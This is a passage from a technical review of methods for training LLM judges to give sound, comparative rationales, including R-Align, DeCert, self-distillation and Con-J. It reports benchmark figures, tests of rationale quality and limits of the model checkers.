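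Part of the gain on HelpSteer3 may also come from memorizing examples. Wang and colleagues converted all of the dataset's justifications into lists for training, and their test pairs come from the same dataset. Hong and colleagues later found that, after they removed ties, multilingual pairs and duplicates, about 918 of the 1,553 remaining validation pairs were identical to pairs in the training set. Unless a team removes these identical pairs, it will partly be testing its judge on examples the judge has already seen.

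This overlap can't explain the gains on other benchmarks:

| Judge | RM-Bench, rewarded for verdicts | RM-Bench, rewarded for both | JudgeBench, rewarded for verdicts | JudgeBench, rewarded for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | 83.6% | 86.7% | 70.0% | 79.1% |
| 30B | 84.9% | 87.1% | 75.7% | 82.0% |

The 30B judge gained most on JudgeBench's code pairs, where its accuracy rose from 76.2% to 95.2%. Its accuracy on the mathematics pairs stayed at 82.1%.

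Instead of one-sided praise, the new judge gave mostly comparisons in one of the two printed cases and mostly criticisms of a single answer in the other. With the lists of moves for Valencia Inferno, it made all three of the expert's points, and four of its five reasons mentioned both answers. One was that A used the right name for the game's setting while B wrote "streets of anger". With the answers about futurize, only one of its five reasons mentioned both. The other four each criticised one answer, and one of them was that B "fabricates a nonexistent flag".

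The experts' lists contain only faults, so the judge can get as much reward for criticizing one answer as for comparing two. Because the tag for single-sided praise doesn't cover such criticism, the 0.05% figure doesn't show how often the judge compared the answers.

### Pass or fail

Lai and colleagues used a simpler reward in their method, R-Align. The judge earns 1 if both its verdict is right and a checking model finds that its rationale contains the decisive factor given in a reference explanation, and 0 otherwise. In their example of the person who froze during a presentation, a judge that prefers the consoling reply earns 1 if its reason is the reply's sympathy and 0 if its reason is the bullet points.

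Gemini 3 Pro, the checker in their tests, would have cost too much to run throughout training. The team therefore used gpt-oss-120b, whose decisions agreed with Gemini's fairly well (F1 scores of 84 to 91 out of 100 on the three test sets). Spurious correctness, the share of right verdicts with the wrong reasons, fell for both sizes of judge:

| Test set | 8B, rewarded for verdicts | 8B, R-Align | 14B, rewarded for verdicts | 14B, R-Align |
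|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 44.6% | 34.6% | 46.9% | 29.2% |
| RewardBench 2 | 25.9% | 21.7% | 29.0% | 14.6% |
| PPE-Preference | 47.4% | 34.9% | 45.7% | 26.9% |

The 14B judge also did better on all three sets than it had before any training, so the reward did more than undo the harm from outcome-only training. Verdict accuracy changed less. Compared with the outcome-only version, the 14B judge gained 0.8 points on HelpSteer3, 3.9 on RewardBench 2 and nothing on PPE-Preference.

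A pass-or-fail reward leaves the judge some easy ways to earn a pass. A rationale that lists a dozen differences is more likely to include the decisive one than a rationale that lists two. Under its instructions, the checker fails rationales that invent faults, but it doesn't penalize padding or require the judge to say how the other answer does on the decisive factor.

### Scoring an argument without an answer key

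Both rewards depend on an expert's explanation, so a judge can lose marks for a sound reason that the expert didn't think of. Sun and colleagues avoided this with DeCert, the method behind their low rates of single-sided praise. It assesses the judge's own argument, giving each rationale three scores from 0 to 1.

*Soundness* measures whether the rationale's claims are true and its conclusions follow. A model splits the rationale into claims, checks the facts against the two answers, and checks each inference against the claims it rests on. A conclusion can't score higher than its weakest premise. If "B tells the user to chill the basil" scores 0.9 and the step to "so B's advice will blacken the leaves" scores 0.8, the conclusion scores 0.8.

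*Coverage* measures how well the rationale deals with the important issues. Another model reads the request and both answers, but not the rationale, then lists up to six important issues and rates the importance of each from 1 to 3. If three issues are rated 3, 2 and 1, and the rationale makes a fully sound point about only the first, coverage is 3/6, or 0.5. A claim can count towards only one issue.

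*Decision support* measures whether the comparisons in the rationale are enough to justify the verdict. Each criterion, such as correctness or clarity, has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If the rationale doesn't establish how the answers compare on a criterion, the calculation assumes that the criterion counts against the verdict. When every comparison is either clear or missing, the formula becomes

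margin = weight for the verdict − weight against it − weight left open

support = (1 + margin) / 2

Suppose two criteria have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the judge picks A. If the rationale establishes that A is better on the first criterion and doesn't mention the second, the margin is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and support is 0.6. If it also establishes a tie on the second, that weight is no longer open, and support rises to 0.8. If it doesn't compare the answers on either criterion, the margin is −1 and support is 0.

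A rationale that only praises A therefore gets no support score, even if the praise is true. Of the three rewards, this one most directly penalizes a failure to compare.

The support score also penalises judges that stop early because one error has settled the comparison. For science questions, Sun and colleagues gave correctness a weight of 0.40. If answer A has the right number and answer B has the wrong one, a judge that says so and stops scores only 0.4. It can raise this to 0.7 by establishing ties on every other criterion.

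The overall quality of a rationale is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, so a zero on any of them makes the total zero. One of the paper's examples asks how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 trillion metres. Answer A correctly says about 6.62 hours. Answer B gets a unit conversion wrong and says about five minutes. Two sampled judgments both picked A, but one found the conversion error and the other called B's conclusion "factually correct":

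| Rationale | Soundness | Coverage | Decision support | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds B's error | 0.944 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Calls B's result correct | 0.232 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.488 |

Both rationales concluded that A was better on the criteria they discussed, so decision support couldn't tell them apart. The other two scores could.

DeCert uses these scores to choose training examples, not as rewards during reinforcement learning. For each pair of answers, the team sampled three judgments from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B, and ranked them by

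(verdict + 0.5 × quality) / 1.5

where the verdict counts as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. A right verdict scores at least 0.67 and a wrong one at most 0.33, so good reasons can't rescue a wrong verdict. The judge then learned to prefer the highest-ranked judgment to the lowest. When all the verdicts were right, the team used the pair only if the two rationales differed in quality by more than 0.25.

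### How much of the gain came from the reasons?

On HelpSteer3, DeCert raised a Llama judge's accuracy from 63.9% to 73.0% and a Qwen judge's from 65.2% to 71.5%. Position-consistent accuracy, which requires the right verdict in both orders, rose from 45.2% to 60.0% for Llama and from 53.6% to 62.9% for Qwen. Sun and colleagues achieved these gains without training the judges on swapped pairs.

Llama's 14.8-point gain is relative to an untrained judge, and 8.9 points of it came from the first stage of training, in which the model imitated selected judgments. Some of those judgments came from GPT-4o, so Llama may have improved in this stage just by learning from a stronger judge. Qwen gained only 0.2 points from imitation and the rest of its improvement from the ordered pairs.

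Sun and colleagues trained other judges on the same data, choosing examples only by verdict. DeCert beat these judges on RM-Bench by 3.7 points with Llama and 2.7 with Qwen, and on JudgeBench by 3.5 with Llama and 3.7 with Qwen. These gains are smaller, but they are better evidence that choosing examples by their reasons helped.

The reasons improved too. Non sequiturs fell from 21.5% to 3.3%, and generic claims of correctness fell from 35.0% to 25.1%. The score against the experts' lists rose to 0.2624, although DeCert never used those lists in training. Without the pairs chosen for their reasons, the score was 0.2212.

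The result depends heavily on how the three scores are combined. Llama's position-consistent accuracy on RM-Bench was 52.9% with the cube root and 43.0% with an ordinary average. It was 46.7% without any pairs chosen for their reasons. Unless the gap between 43.0% and 46.7% is due to chance, a poorly designed score for reasons can lead to lower accuracy than no such score.

### Changing the evidence

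A judge trained to write comparisons might learn only to sound as if it is comparing. Sun and colleagues tested for this by making a small edit to one answer in each of about 1,000 pairs to change an important issue, then checking whether the rationale changed too. In the basil example, one could edit answer B to recommend the counter instead of the fridge. A judge that still criticized B for recommending the fridge would be making a false claim.

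| Judge | Rationale takes account of the edit, before | After DeCert | Rationale repeats an outdated claim, before | After DeCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 64.5% | 88.9% | 34.0% | 11.1% |
| Qwen | 87.2% | 93.4% | 30.5% | 7.3% |

Qwen's two figures before DeCert add up to more than 100%. If they cover the same pairs, at least 17.7% of its rationales both mentioned the change and repeated the outdated claim. DeCert nearly eliminated that overlap.

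This is the best evidence that a judge learned more than a format from any of these rewards. After training, the judges' rationales depended more closely on the content of the answers. But the test covers only the rationales, and a judge could describe the edited answer accurately and still choose the winner for other reasons.

### Teaching a judge which criterion to use

The rewards above give one score to a whole judgment. Hong and colleagues instead gave the judge feedback on each word, using the short reasons HelpSteer3's annotators had written.

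The same model made the same judgment twice, once with the annotator's reason and once without it. The version given the reason served as the teacher. At each step, training moved the other version's next-word probabilities towards the teacher's. This is called self-distillation, because the model learns from itself.

Seeing the annotator's reason could either concentrate the teacher's probability on one criterion or spread it over several. In one case, the annotator had complained that an explanation of a legal term was "difficult to read", and the teacher put almost all its probability on readability as the next criterion. In another, the model gave originality a probability of 83% as a criterion for a story. The annotator had asked for verifiable facts, and the teacher spread its probability over several alternatives, including correctness and fidelity.

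Hong and colleagues argue that the first kind of change teaches the judge to repeat a particular word, while the second teaches it which criteria would suit the request. They measured the change by entropy *H*, which is higher when a model is less certain of the next word:

Δ*H* = *H*(without the reason) − *H*(with the reason)

They trained only on the 30% of words in each judgment with the lowest Δ*H*, which include the places where the reason made the model less certain. The results for a 30B judge were:

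| Test | Outcome-only training | Self-distillation, all words | Self-distillation, selected words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (RM-Bench) | 74.1% | 76.7% | 80.5% |
| Factuality (RewardBench 2) | 71.8% | 78.5% | 79.2% |
| Staying on topic (RewardBench 2) | 80.0% | 86.3% | 85.7% |
| Mathematics (RewardBench 2) | 87.4% | 81.4% | 84.2% |
| Average of both benchmarks | 80.3% | 80.2% | 82.5% |

Self-distillation helped where the judge had to work out what mattered. Outcome-only training did better on the mathematics pairs in the table, where the criterion is obvious and the hard part is applying it. Training on a random 30% of words averaged 79.6%, so the choice of which words to train on made a difference.

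A judge that chooses the right criterion may still fail to compare the answers. It could correctly decide that readability matters and then discuss the readability of only one answer. Hong and colleagues measured accuracy and the variety of criteria that judges used, and neither measure would reveal this.

### Learning from opposite judgments

A judge's reasons can also improve without being rewarded. In *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B judge on pairs of its own judgments, one with the right verdict and one with a wrong verdict or none, a method they call Con-J (short for contrastive judgments). The model often gave the same verdict every time, so to guarantee a judgment on each side, the team also told it that A was better and asked for a rationale, then did the same for B.

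Training the judge to imitate only right judgments hardly helped. On creative tasks, its accuracy was 53.6% before training, 54.6% after imitation and 72.4% after learning from contrasting pairs of judgments. On mathematics, the figures were 63.4%, 64.2% and 85.0%. According to the team, "answer 1 has logical errors" is right for some pairs of answers and wrong for others, so a judge that only imitates good judgments may learn the phrase without learning when it applies.

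The rationales for mathematics problems also improved. Human raters scored their correctness at 3.47 out of 5 on average, up from 2.95 before training. *SpeechCritic* (2026), which trains a model to judge recordings of speech, also found that rewarding verdicts could make the cited evidence more specific and accurate. So outcome-only training doesn't always make reasons worse. Mathematics may be an easier case, because a right verdict there is better evidence of sound reasoning.

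But Con-J gives a judge no incentive to compare. A rationale that only praises the right answer can serve as the good example, and one that only praises the wrong answer as the bad example. The rationales' consistency with the verdicts also fell slightly, from 2.91 to 2.87 out of 3. In one case, soldiers had built 350 metres a day for three days and had two more days to finish a 2,000-metre line. The judge rightly chose the answer of 475 metres a day, but its rationale called the wrong answer "straightforward and accurate".

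Ye and colleagues also tested whether better rationales make better training examples. They had GPT-4o sort correct judgments by the quality of their rationales, then trained one judge on 3,181 judgments with good rationales and another on the same number with weaker rationales. The first judge reached 67.6% accuracy and the second 64.3%. However, the two training sets covered different questions, and the good rationales may have come from clearer questions.

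### Who marks the reasons?

A reward for a judge's reasons can be only as good as the explanations they are checked against. For most of their training data and two of their test sets, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write these explanations after showing it which answer had won. They instructed it to support the label and, if it found no important difference, to "explain how minor factors (tone, brevity, formatting) justify" the result. When the label is wrong or arbitrary, Gemini therefore has to invent a justification, and R-Align rewards the judge for giving the same one, even though it may rest on something as minor as bullet points.

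The fall in spurious correctness doesn't depend only on explanations that Gemini wrote from labels. On HelpSteer3, where Gemini summarised human comments, R-Align lowered the 14B judge's rate by about 18 points, nearly as much as on PPE-Preference, where Gemini had only labels.

Lai and colleagues accept that several reasons can justify the same verdict, but they doubt this matters much in practice, because strong models such as GPT-5 usually name the factor in the reference. This agreement is some evidence that the references aren't arbitrary, but strong models may also agree with Gemini because they have similar habits. An unusual but valid reason would still get no credit.

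Without an answer key, the checker's judgment matters more. DeCert's coverage score depends on a list of issues written by GPT-4o-mini. On 500 examples where people had identified the important issues, GPT-4o-mini found only 29% of those issues, and 32% of the issues it listed were on the human list. The larger GPT-4o found 30%. A judge can therefore get a perfect coverage score while missing most of what people thought important.

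Checkers may also be least reliable where judges most need correcting. Ye and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings of rationales with human ratings. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement on correctness was 0.62 when GPT-4o could pick the better answer itself, but only 0.13 when it couldn't. Where people and GPT-4o disagreed about whether a rationale supported its verdict, GPT-4o was always more generous, giving credit to vague praise that didn't say which answer it was about.

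Sun and colleagues tested DeCert's scores by editing 2,000 judgments. Harmful edits, but not harmless ones, should have lowered the overall score by more than 0.05.

| Edit to the judgment | Should the score fall? | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Replace evidence with invented details | Yes | 89.5% |
| Remove points that support the verdict | Yes | 67.4% |
| Reverse the verdict but keep the reasons | Yes | 92.0% |
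| Add a true advantage of the losing answer | No | 83.5% |
| Add true but irrelevant details | No | 79.5% |

The score missed about a third of the removals, which is worrying in a method meant to stop judges from leaving things out. It also fell in 16.5% of cases when the only change was a true concession to the losing answer, so a judge trained on these scores would sometimes learn that being fair lowers its score.

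### Do the better reasons decide the verdict?

Ye and colleagues trained another version of their judge to give a verdict without a rationale. It scored 72.6% on creative tasks (compared with 72.4% for the judge that wrote reasons first), 84.1% on mathematics (compared with 85.0%) and 71.0% on code (compared with 70.1%). The written reasons evidently added little or nothing to accuracy on ordinary test pairs.

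They mattered more when the training data was misleading. The team padded the better answer in every training pair, so that a judge could succeed by choosing the longer one. They then tested the judges on unaltered pairs:

| Test pairs | Judge with a rationale | Judge without a rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer is longer | 68.0% | 83.0% |
| Better answer is no longer than the other | 58.7% | 47.1% |

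The judge without a rationale depended much more on length, so learning to write reasons affected how the other judge chose, not only how it explained its choices. But the experiment doesn't show that this judge reached its verdicts through the reasons it wrote. Training on rationales may instead have changed how it read the answers.

Rewards for reasons could also make a judge better at reading answers, by teaching it to find the faults that experts notice, even if it picks a winner before it writes anything. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't establish whether the rationales reflect how the judge decided. That may not matter to a developer who only needs accurate verdicts, but *SpeechCritic* warns that detailed diagnostic language can make a wrong judgment look credible, and these rewards teach judges to write in more detail.
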